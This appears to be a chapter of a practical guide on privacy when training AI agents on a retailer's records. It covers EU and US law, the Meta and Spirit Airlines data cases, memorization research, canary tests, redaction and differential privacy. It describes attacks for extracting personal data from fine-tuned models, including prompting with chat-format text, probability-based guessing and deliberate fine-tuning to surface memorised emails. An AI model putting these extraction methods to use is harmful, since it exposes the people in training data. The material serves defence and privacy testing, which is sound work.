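Commentators disagree about how much the amendment would change. KIberblick notes that AI developers already often rely on legitimate interest, and that the new article would give this contested practice a firmer legal basis. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. It dismisses the added references to the right to object and to companies' general duties because both would apply anyway. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting the Commission's version, together with an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in training material.

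If noyb is right, a company would hardly have to weigh its customers' interests, while on the narrower reading it would still have to weigh them case by case. The retailer can't plan on either outcome, so it should write down why it needs each kind of record and how it protects the people involved, as the current law requires.

Member states rejected another proposal that would have helped companies that share data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wanted records with names replaced by codes to no longer be personal data for a company without the means to identify the people behind them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. The change would have helped the retailer little with its own training, because it holds the list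 that links customer numbers to names.

### Keeping records and deleting them

A company may keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. Tax law may require the retailer to keep invoices for years, but that doesn't give it the right to train on them. Training files also need their own deletion dates. Otherwise, the retailer could delete tickets after two years and still have copies in an old training file.

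Customers can ask for deletion sooner. The GDPR gives them a right to erasure if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that they have withdrawn. Exceptions include records that the company must keep by law. The company normally has a month to respond.

Removing a ticket from a database is simple, but a model may already have learned from it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this problem in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, whether directly from the weights or by asking the model questions. Assessing that chance means considering all the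 means someone would be reasonably likely to use.

If the retailer's model fails that test, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the training file. An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the company, order it to erase data or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model. The opinion guides national authorities and is not a court ruling. It relies on the current definition of personal data, which remains in place for now after the Council decided to keep it.

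Individual customers have less power over a model once it has been trained. ztfr.eu calls the right to object "largely theoretical" at that point, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. (The section on limiting what a retrained model can reveal covers technical attempts to remove it.) As with poisoned ratings, the dependable remedy is to retrain from an earlier checkpoint without those records.

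Even then, the retailer may not retrain soon enough. If it retrains every eight weeks and a customer asks for deletion the day after a run, the next model without that customer's data will arrive almost eight weeks later, after the one month allowed for a response. The retailer can reduce this risk by holding new cases for a few weeks before training, so that early deletion requests arrive before the data is used, and by keeping personal details out of the examples.

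The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the FTC has made companies delete models. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of misleading users about face recognition, and required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar requirement in 2023 over its use of face recognition in shops.

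All three cases ended in settlements that bind only the companies involved, and none concerned a language model. Still, they show that a company can lose the model as well as the data. If the retailer trained one model on five years of tickets but had no right to use one year's worth, it might have to discard the whole model. Keeping records of each training run and an older checkpoint trained without those tickets would limit the loss.

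### Recording how staff work

A company that wants agents to do office work may want to record its employees doing that work. In April 2026, Meta began collecting keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents from its US employees' work computers through a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. Meta wanted to teach agents ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026), the programme covered about 200 apps and websites.

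At first, Meta employees could not opt out of having their activity recorded for AI training. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme. They feared it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared it would train their replacements. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

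Internal documents obtained by Reuters showed that the software also captured what European colleagues and customers wrote to Americans, although Meta had said that the programme did not monitor its European staff. The Next Web reports that Meta presented this as accidental overflow. noyb replied that daily collection on such a scale could not be incidental. It also said that people had written those messages to do their jobs, a purpose it considers incompatible with training an AI model. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, had not opened a formal investigation by June 2026.

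Meta also could not look up or delete a particular person's data, according to NewsX's summary of the Reuters report. Any company that strips names from conversations can end up unable to find one person's messages, even though a colleague who reads them may recognise the writer at once.

Then Meta discovered that the collected data was open to employees across the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes a security notice that listed 45,000 tables, with data including private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly. It suspended the programme and indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. Business Standard reports that, as of September, Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

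The leak could have happened without a trained model, because the training store was itself a new collection of sensitive records. Meta created the risk as soon as it filled the store.

It is easier for the retailer to use only what employees write specifically for training, such as a refusal that a reviewer has corrected. The retailer should tell employees in advance that it will train on these corrections, and keep them out of performance reviews. European regulators rarely regard employees' consent as freely given, because employers have so much power over them, so asking for consent is of limited help.

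### What remains after the names are gone

Spirit Airlines, a US carrier, shut down in May 2026 and put its business data up for sale in bankruptcy. Google won the auction in August with a bid of $10 million. The sale covered about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, according to Fortune (2026), so Google bid less than two cents a message. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) also lists human resources information, financial databases and audits. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) adds about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records. The sale excluded the 97.5 million passenger profiles.

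Google said it would receive no personal information because a third party would remove it first, but the flight attendants' union still objected. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* pointed out the conflict of interest. *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*, written by lawyers for Law360, argued that US bankruptcy law has gaps in its privacy protections, particularly for employees.

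Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that the objections led Google to agree to exclude health records, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. Google also promised not to try to re-identify anyone, and accepted a review of the cleaned data by an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that the risk remains, because someone may connect the data points whenever such a dataset is copied or breached.

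These safeguards protect people but do little to hide how Spirit ran its business, which is much of what Google was paying for. An agent that does office tasks needs examples of how staff move a problem from an email to a spreadsheet to a decision, and those examples are still useful after every name is removed. The Next Web also notes that Google Cloud signed a five-year partnership with the airline Ryanair in August, covering fleet operations and maintenance scheduling. There is no evidence that Ryanair will benefit from Spirit's records, but the knowledge leak Brown describes could happen through this kind of partnership.

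Spirit had stopped flying and its creditors wanted the money, so it had little to lose by giving up its methods. The retailer is still in business, and its rules for spotting fraudulent returns would be valuable to competitors and fraudsters even with customers' names removed. Its records may also contain other companies' secrets that it has promised to keep confidential, such as a supplier's prices or known defects. It should therefore check its records for trade secrets separately from its check for personal data.

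### An eligibility table for the retailer

The table shows how these rules apply to the retailer's main records, assuming that the retailer is the controller, trains a model only for its own use and relies on legitimate interest.

| Record | Main problem | Use in training | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Names, addresses, occasional health details | Yes, for selected cases | Remove identities; leave out health details and customers who have objected |
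| Chat logs | Card numbers and passwords in free text | Only the passages that teach the task | A person reads each passage after automatic removal |
| Payment records | Card and bank details | No | The agent checks the amount through a tool when it needs it |
| Staff notes | Opinions about customers and colleagues | Only corrections written for training | Tell staff in advance; never use them to rate performance |
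| Tool calls | Access keys | Yes | Keep the tool's name, the order's age and the result |
| Fraud rules and supplier terms | Trade secrets | No | Keep them in documents with restricted access |

Suppose the retailer applies the table to its 400 examples of disputed faults. It removes 24 because they describe injuries, 9 because the customers have objected or asked for deletion, and 7 because they belong to other shops on its website. That leaves 360, which is probably enough for a first training run.

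Losing the 24 injury cases matters, though, because a kettle that burns someone is the clearest and most urgent kind of fault, and the training data will now contain no examples of it. The retailer can have staff write invented cases to fill the gap. Until it has tested a model trained on them, it can send every message that mentions an injury straight to a person.

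## How a retrained model can reveal sensitive records

Suppose the software that cleans the retailer's 360 training examples fails to remove one customer's mobile number. After training, a stranger who types that customer's name might get the number back. A model that can reproduce part of a training record like this has memorized it. Models don't memorize every detail of their training data, and experiments have identified several conditions that make memorization more likely.

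### Why training stores some records

Supervised training makes a model more likely to produce the text of each training example. The model can learn most of a refund reply from patterns that many replies share, such as the 14-day rule or a polite closing. No shared pattern predicts a particular customer's phone number, so the model can learn the number only by memorizing it.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tested this with invented job applicants. Models had to produce each applicant's "portal number", which an unstated rule determined from details in the applicant's file. The models learned the rule when it was easy and stored almost none of the numbers, but when it was too hard to learn, they linked each number to the applicant's name and ID.

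Training for many passes over the data increases the risk. Memorization kept rising until training had run for about ten times the number of passes that gave the best results on held-out examples. Stopping when those results were best avoided much of the memorization, but not all of it. Small training sets and larger weight changes at each step also increased memorization. The retailer has only 360 examples, so each case has a large influence on the weights.

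Models are especially likely to memorize rare details. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues put 20 files whose answers were random four-digit numbers into a training set of 2,000. The models memorized those numbers far more strongly than when they trained on the 20 files alone. The ordinary files kept improving the overall test score for several more passes, and each pass was another chance to memorize the random numbers. A good average score can therefore hide that a model has memorized a few unusual customers' details.

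Repetition usually increases the risk too, but it doesn't reliably predict which details can be extracted. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied names in German hospital records. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the training task matter more.

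The evidence conflicts on whether larger models reveal more sensitive records after fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, found that fine-tuning lowered the share of email addresses they recovered by 0.6 percentage points in a model with 3 billion weights, but raised it by 4.8 points in one with 7 billion and 13.8 points in one with 14 billion. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when training stopped at the best point. The retailer should test the model it plans to use rather than judge the risk by the model's size.

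### Three harms to the people in the records

The most obvious harm is extraction, in which someone gets the model to reproduce a phone number, an access key or a passage from a complaint.

Membership inference shows only that a record was in the training data, but that alone can be sensitive. If the retailer trained a model on returns it suspected were fraudulent, anyone who found that a customer's return was included would learn that the retailer had suspected that customer. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares the fine-tuned model with the original on a given text. It looks at the places where the fine-tuned model still predicts the wrong next word. If the text was in the training data, the fine-tuned model usually gives the right word a higher probability in those places than the original model does.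 The test requires the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text, but no further training.

A model can also reveal a private fact without reproducing the record's wording. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attached invented patient IDs to real medical cases and trained models to give the diagnosis. They then asked for the diagnosis given only the ID. A model can answer correctly only by guessing or by having memorized which patient had which illness, so they compared its scores for patients in the training data with its scores for other patients. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a model that mentions a customer's burned hand when given only the customer number.

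### Measuring memorization with planted secrets

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a small model on the text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first three digits of the number, the model completed the number, even though it had received no excess training.

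They proposed a measure called exposure, which compares the real secret with every other value it could have had:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

N is the number of possible values, and r is the real secret's rank among them, from most to least probable under the model. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the real code ranks first, exposure is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Exposure drops to about 12.3 bits if the code ranks second, 6.6 if it ranks hundredth and 1 if it ranks 5,000th.

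A model that wasn't trained on the code would rank it at random. The code's exposure would be above 1 about half the time and would reach 4 about once in 16 tries, so a company needs dozens of test secrets to draw a conclusion.

Exposure measures how much a secret stands out, not how likely the model is to write it. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the planted nine-digit number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number, but the model gave the whole sentence containing it a probability of only about 1 in 25,000.

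Because a company can't calculate exposure for secrets it doesn't know it has, it can plant canaries, which are invented secrets added to the training data. The retailer could write 60 cases about invented customers, each with a random four-digit code, and train on 30 of them. After training, it would give the model each case without its code and rank all 10,000 possible codes. If median exposure were 9 for the 30 codes used in training and 1 for the other 30, the model would be storing details of this kind, and the retailer could hold back the model. Google applied such tests to Smart Compose, which suggests text as people write emails.

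The result depends heavily on how the company designs its canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted codes for 64 invented customers among about 10,000 questions to a bank. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights, and tested it with the codes removed from the questions.

| How the code appeared in training | Median exposure (maximum 13.3) |
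|---|---|
| In both the question and the reply, 64 times | Below 1.2 |
| Only in the reply, 16 times | 13.3 |
| Only in the reply, 8 times, early in training | 3.7 |
| Only in the reply, 8 times, late in training | 13.3 |
| Only in the reply, 4 times, with no more frequent canaries | 3.4 |
| Only in the reply, 4 times, alongside more frequent canaries | 13.3 |

When the question contained the code, the model learned to copy it and did not need to store it. When the researchers substituted a different code, the model copied that one. The effect of timing also depends on the training settings. When the learning rate declined during training, the early codes had higher exposure than the later ones (8.8 compared with 1.3).

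In a similar experiment closer to an agent's work, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to operate a computer from screenshots. Some tasks involved typing a reference code. When the screenshot showed the code, median exposure was only 1.4 after 128 appearances in training. When they blacked out the code in the screenshot but left it in the typing action, exposure reached its maximum after four appearances.

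A partly cleaned trace may therefore be riskier than an untouched one. If the retailer's software removes a phone number from a tool result but misses it in the agent's reply, the model can no longer copy the number from the tool result during training and has to memorize it. The retailer should plant canaries in both partly cleaned and untouched traces, since a low score on one kind is weak evidence of a low score on the other.

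### What attackers recovered from fine-tuned models

Furukawa and Oprea built medical and legal conversations from real online questions and added invented personal details. Some of these details appeared in the chatbot's replies, for example when it drafted an email to a doctor. They simulated an attacker who knew a person's name and could read the model's probabilities. The table shows how often the right answer was among the attacker's top 50 guesses on the medical data, before and after fine-tuning.

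| Model and detail | What the attacker had | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, email address | Name | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, email address | The conversation without personal details | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, home city | Name | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, date of birth | Name | 0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, email address | Name | 5.5% | 13.2% |

Many email addresses are easy to guess from a name, so the results after fine-tuning need to be compared with those from before it. Fine-tuning added about 8 percentage points to the success rate of an attacker who knew only the name, and about 12 for one who had the rest of the conversation. Google's Gemini leaked addresses at a similar rate, even though the attacker could reach it only through an API.

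Szep and colleagues got weaker results with 26,306 real hospital discharge summaries, in which names appeared in the input but not in the answers the model learned to write. They gave a model with 1 billion weights the exact text before each name, plus the name's first letter. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91, but the number of different names among them stayed at 15. In a model with 8 billion weights, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. These results are somewhat reassuring for a company that keeps personal details out of its target replies, but the smaller model also became more confident about the true names.

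### Secrets that surface after later changes

A model can pass an extraction test and then fail the same test after its next update. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL and two newer models on text containing real email addresses, each of which appeared once. They saved checkpoints during training and gave each one 25,000 short, unrelated prompts. In some settings, up to a third of the memorized addresses became extractable only after further training on other text.

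The trigger was usually overlapping text, such as another person with the same first name. The researchers found 177 addresses that had surfaced late, removed the overlapping text and repeated the training. Only 10 of the addresses could still be extracted afterward.

Adding new people to the training data also put the people already in it at greater risk. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. As they added addresses, extraction of those present from the start rose by as much as 7.5 times.

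Deleting records had a similar side effect. The researchers removed every address they had extracted, retrained from the original model and ran the same prompts again, which produced new addresses. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others, and random differences between training runs did not explain the result. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to extractable. So if the retailer deletes one customer's cases and retrains, it needs to repeat the test for all the remaining customers.

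Later training can make a model reveal private data it memorized earlier, even when the new training data contains no personal information. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used reinforcement learning to reward three models for answering obscure factual questions. They then asked the models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public, leaving out addresses that followed an obvious pattern. The success rate rose from 15.5% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.5% to 5% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The models never produced any of the invented addresses used as a check, so they were recalling real ones.

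DeepSeek refused as often as before, and the models' general abilities held steady, so ordinary release tests would have missed the change. But these results come from the checkpoint where leakage was highest. The training also rewarded recalling rare facts and had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Training an agent to handle refunds may have a smaller effect.

Someone can also fine-tune a model deliberately to extract sensitive records it has learned. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained models on the models' own guesses at people's email addresses, which raised recovery of the true ones by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had previously learned the addresses, but did not rise in a matched model that had never seen them. The method worked much less well on random pairings,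 such as a name and an arbitrary code. Still, a company that lets outsiders fine-tune its model can expose more of what the model has memorised than if it only let them ask questions.

### How the training method affects leakage

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of using the same sensitive examples: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning guided by a reward model trained on the examples, and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains the main model directly on people's preferences without a reward model. The researchers gave each model the start of an example and counted near-exact completions, excluding those that a model trained without the examples could also produce. They also tested invented file paths containing people's names.

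| Use of the examples | Code memorized | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training (IPO) | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |

A reward model passes very little information to the main model, because it returns only a score for text that the main model has already written. Supervised training, by contrast, trains the main model directly on text that contains the secret. To learn a random four-digit code from a reward model, the main model would first have to generate the code by luck, with a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per attempt.

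The comparison with IPO is less certain because Pappu and colleagues tested IPO on Gemma models and the other two methods on Gemini Nano. The models trained with IPO also leaked almost none of the file paths, so IPO's disadvantage may depend on the kind of secret. ORPO, which Airbnb used, also trains directly on preferred replies. The retailer should assume that a model trained with ORPO can store those replies until a canary test shows otherwise.

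Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably erase what a model memorized in earlier training. Of the 319 code examples that one model had memorized during supervised fine-tuning, it still had 43–47% memorized after reinforcement learning. For file paths, the result depended on the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier version. With a strong penalty, the model reproduced the paths as often as before (54.8% of the time), and with a weak one, the rate fell to 12.6%. Companies often train on supervised examples first, so a secret in those examples can remain in the model after later training.

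The requests used in reinforcement learning can also leak. Pappu and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of them were memorized after 70 passes. But in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on maths problems, only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The model then wrote out some of its reinforcement learning questions word for word. Users can do this with open models but normally not with hosted ones, because it requires control over the chat format.

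Barbero and colleagues also found that matching text letter by letter missed at least nine-tenths of the leaked training data, because the models changed small details. Missing a reworded fraud rule matters a lot because a competitor can still use it, whereas a phone number with a wrong digit is useless.

Membership tests may also miss data used in reinforcement learning. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representation to Readout* that this training can change a model's behaviour without raising the probabilities these tests rely on. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the retailer's reinforcement learning left no trace of a customer.

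These results favour using sensitive judgements to train a reward model and keeping supervised examples as free of sensitive data as possible. But the reward model may also store secrets, so the company has to protect both the model and its training data.

### From one business customer to another

Carlini and colleagues worried that Smart Compose, which learned from millions of people's emails, could suggest to one user a number that another had typed. A vendor that trains one support model for many shops creates the same risk of exposing one business's data to another.

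Suppose the retailer refunds damaged goods worth up to $15 without asking for them back, and keeps that limit secret to deter fraud. Its vendor trains a shared model on traces from 200 shops, including some in which the agent applied the limit. An employee at a rival shop then asks the model for the usual limit on refunds without a return, and gets the answer $15. This knowledge leak is more direct than the one Brown describes, because the rival learns the exact limit. Database permissions can't prevent it because they don't affect what the model has already learned.

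A shared search index can also expose one business customer's information to another. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes how one customer could write a query that retrieves another's private document. A vendor can prevent this by giving each customer a separate index or filtering the results. It can't filter a shared model's weights in the same way, because every customer's examples have changed the same weights.

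To keep customers' training separate, *SerenAI* (2026) recommends giving each customer an adapter, a small set of extra weights that only that customer uses, where the contract allows training. This protects the retailer's secrets from rival shops, but its shoppers still share one model, which could reveal one shopper's phone number to another.

A shared model also makes the retailer's risk depend on other companies' data. If Borkar and colleagues' results apply here, names in another shop's next batch of tickets could make it possible to extract an older record from the retailer. The retailer would not be able to tell that the batch had arrived, so its contract should require the vendor to repeat the leakage tests after every update.

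### What laboratory rates mean for normal use

In Furukawa and Oprea's test, an extraction rate of 16% means that an attacker who made 50 guesses at each of 100 people's email addresses would include the right one for about 16 people, compared with about 8 without the fine-tuning. It doesn't mean that 16% of conversations will leak something, because the attacker chose people who were in the training data, asked for a specific detail and read probabilities that a shopper in a chat window never sees. The attacker would also have to work out which guess was right, which is easy with email addresses, since a fraudster can write to all 50, but much harder with a diagnosis.

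Some leaks take less effort. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports sending 5,000 blank email headers to GPT-J-6B, an older open model. The replies contained 374 different addresses from emails in the model's training data. Models also invent realistic addresses, so when a shopper reports seeing a stranger's details, the retailer has to check its training records for them before treating the report as a leak.

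Reading a sample of ordinary replies is likely to miss rare leaks, just as random reviews are likely to miss rare faults. Canaries give an earlier warning because they can show that a secret has risen from 5,000th to 10th most likely among the possible secrets the model could write, even while the model is still very unlikely to write it.

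## Limiting what a retrained model can reveal

A model can't reveal a phone number that was never in its training data, so the retailer should first keep sensitive details out of that data, then limit the harm from any it misses.

### Collecting less and redacting the rest

Redaction means finding sensitive details in a text and removing or replacing them. It works best early, before the details are copied elsewhere. According to *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), each message goes to the company hosting the model, into application logs and into stored traces. The retailer could prevent some of these copies by having its order tool return "delivered 20 days ago" instead of a full record with the customer's name and address.

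If 10,000 cases a week contain five identifiers each, a tool that finds 99% of the identifiers still misses 500. The share it finds is called recall, and in many tests recall is much lower.

*Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) compared several tools on more than 10,000 customer service conversations containing invented personal details. Two widely used tools, Microsoft's Presidio and Google's DLP, found 56% and 65% of these details. A language model running on the company's own computers, told to replace every name and number, found 99%.

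That last result is for the researchers' own method, which also replaces dates. If it changed "20 days ago" to "10 days ago" in a case that ended in a refusal, training on the cleaned case would teach the retailer's agent to refuse valid returns. The retailer therefore has to exempt the order's age from replacement.

Replacing details usually preserves more of a text's value than deleting them. One method that only deleted words reached 98% recall, but a small model trained on its output was off by 0.417 on average in predicting a conversation's emotional tone on a scale from −1 to 1. When a language model replaced the details instead, the average error was 0.029.

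Recall also depends on the text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter, a free redaction model, found 98% of sensitive text on one benchmark but 79.5% on a set of legal and medical questions. Further training on a tenth of the second dataset raised the second figure to 96%. The filter found 92% of phone numbers when the preceding words identified them as phone numbers, but only 32% when the numbers stood alone. Customers asked for a phone number often reply with just the digits, so the retailer should give the tool whole conversations rather than single messages.

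The most sensitive details can be the hardest to find. In the *REDACT* (2026) benchmark, Presidio found 7% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%.

| Tool | Text | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Customer service conversations | 56% |
| Google DLP | Customer service conversations | 65% |
| Language model that replaces names and numbers | Customer service conversations | 99% |
| Privacy Filter | Multilingual benchmark | 98% |
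| Privacy Filter, before further training | Legal and medical questions | 79.5% |
| Presidio | Highly sensitive details | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highly sensitive details | 77% |

These figures are hard to compare because benchmarks define sensitive details differently. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) note that datasets can differ on whether the last four digits of a card number count. People also disagree about what to redact. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people redacted documents and agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the details that always need removal, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context. The retailer therefore needs to write down what counts as sensitive and measure recall on its own cases.

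Agent traces also contain passwords and access keys, sometimes split across lines or inside a command. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) planted 852 such credentials in invented agent sessions. Software that replaced credentials with labels such as "API_KEY" still exposed 23.5% of them. Their system, which tracks each value and its variants through a session, exposed none.

Crude redaction also made agents fail most tasks. When generic labels replaced private values, four models completed only 2.5% of 200 test tasks, compared with 89.5% to 100% when the replacements were realistic and kept the original format. These were live agents on artificial tasks, but a model trained on traces full of generic labels might likewise learn to put them in its tool calls.

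Tracking values through a trace also helps with the partly cleaned cases that Schwarzschild and colleagues' results suggest are especially risky. Once the retailer's software finds a phone number anywhere in a trace, it should replace every copy with the same invented number. Unlike a general-purpose tool, the retailer can also search the trace for each customer's exact name, email address and phone number, because its order system already holds them.

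Some cases are better left out of the training data entirely. *TrajLong* (2026), which trains models on traces of real office and software work, removes users' identities, excludes some organizations and uses a language model to screen for sensitive personal information or confidential projects. Screening is especially important for trade secrets because they are harder to remove from a text than names. *RedAct* (2026), a separate project from the benchmark, removes confidential procedures from agent traces, but 29.4% of the key items remained after its edits.

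### Identifying people from context

A case can identify someone even after all names are removed. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested this with 822 invented interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. They asked AI models, most with web search, to name the person behind each interview. The table covers 143 interviews in which at least one model succeeded.

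| Protection | Average success of 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| No further protection | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and other entities | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Plausible false details replace the true ones | 34.2% |

After masking alone, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and a time period. False details gave better protection but made the text less accurate.

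The retailer's customers are probably harder to identify, since the researchers chose people with public profiles and then tested protections on interviews whose speakers a model had already identified. Across all 822 interviews, the best attackers succeeded about 48% of the time. The risk also exists with real text. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific published work. Few of the retailer's customers have published research, but a customer who mentions running the only bakery on an island is easy to find. Staff should look for such combinations of details as well as names.

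### Training on rewritten or invented cases

Instead of editing real cases, the retailer can have a language model rewrite them or invent new ones. Neither approach reliably removes secrets.

A rewritten case usually describes the same events, so the bakery owner may still be recognisable. Invented cases carry a different risk if the model that writes them was fine-tuned on real ones. That model may have memorised a customer's number and may put it into an invented conversation, which then becomes training data for the agent.

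Generating many examples from a few real cases can also repeat private information many times. NVIDIA produced 5,000 artificial examples from four real errors. If one of those errors had contained a customer's name, and the generator had copied it each time it used that error, roughly 1,250 examples could have included the name.

Trade secrets are even harder to remove, because useful examples have to follow the company's real rules. If the retailer's invented cases show refunds without a return only up to $15, a model can learn that secret limit from them as easily as from real cases.

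Testing the rewritten text before using it can reduce these risks. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li and Li (2026) remove identifying clues, have a model reconstruct the passage, and choose among the results partly by how well they resist an attack. Web-search agents made fewer identifications from this text than from the output of the other tested methods that lacked a formal privacy guarantee.

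The retailer could instead ask staff to write cases from a list of common faults, without looking at any individual customer's ticket. It can then reject any case that shares a name, number or long phrase with a real ticket. This takes staff time, and the cases are less realistic because invented customers tend to explain their problems more clearly than real ones.

### Differential privacy

Redaction protects only the details that someone finds. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition:

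Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is a randomized training procedure, and D and D′ are training sets that differ in one record. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete a certain phone number. ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely those results can become when the record is included, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

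The permitted ratio, e^ε, rises from about 2.7 at ε = 1 to 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a customer's four-digit code from a model trained without that customer's record. Ignoring δ, training on the record can raise that chance to at most about 1 in 3,700 at ε = 1 and almost 30% at ε = 8. Real attacks may succeed much less often than these limits allow.

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, the computer works out a gradient for each example, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would make the model fit that example better. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the weights. DP-SGD changes this calculation to

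g = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, and B is the number of examples in the batch. The developers choose C, the maximum length allowed for any example's gradient. Clipping shortens longer gradients to C, so with C = 1, gradient lengths of 0.5, 1 and 10 become 0.5, 1 and 1. This stops an unusual case from having ten times the influence of an ordinary one.

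The computer then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every weight's total. A larger σ gives more privacy but less accurate training. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so the noise per example is a hundred times smaller in a batch of 4,000 than in a batch of 40. The method therefore suits large datasets much better than the retailer's 360 examples.

Finally, software keeps a running total of the privacy loss, since every training step reveals a little more. Later runs on the same records add to this total, which *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls composition. Simply adding six runs with ε = 2 gives a total of 12, which permits a ratio of about 163,000. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but reusing old cases in every run still weakens the guarantee.

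The same addition makes a person harder to protect than a record. If a customer has 20 records, each protected at ε = 1, the limit for all 20 together is ε = 20. The permitted ratio is then about 485 million, which is no practical protection. The retailer could use only one case per customer, or clip each customer's combined contribution. But if 10,000 cases came from 500 customers with 20 cases each, clipping by customer would leave only 500 contributions to mask with noise.

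Differential privacy also does little to protect a secret that appears in many customers' records. The $15 limit may affect hundreds of cases, so a model can learn it even if no single case has much influence on the model.

#### Measured protection and loss of quality

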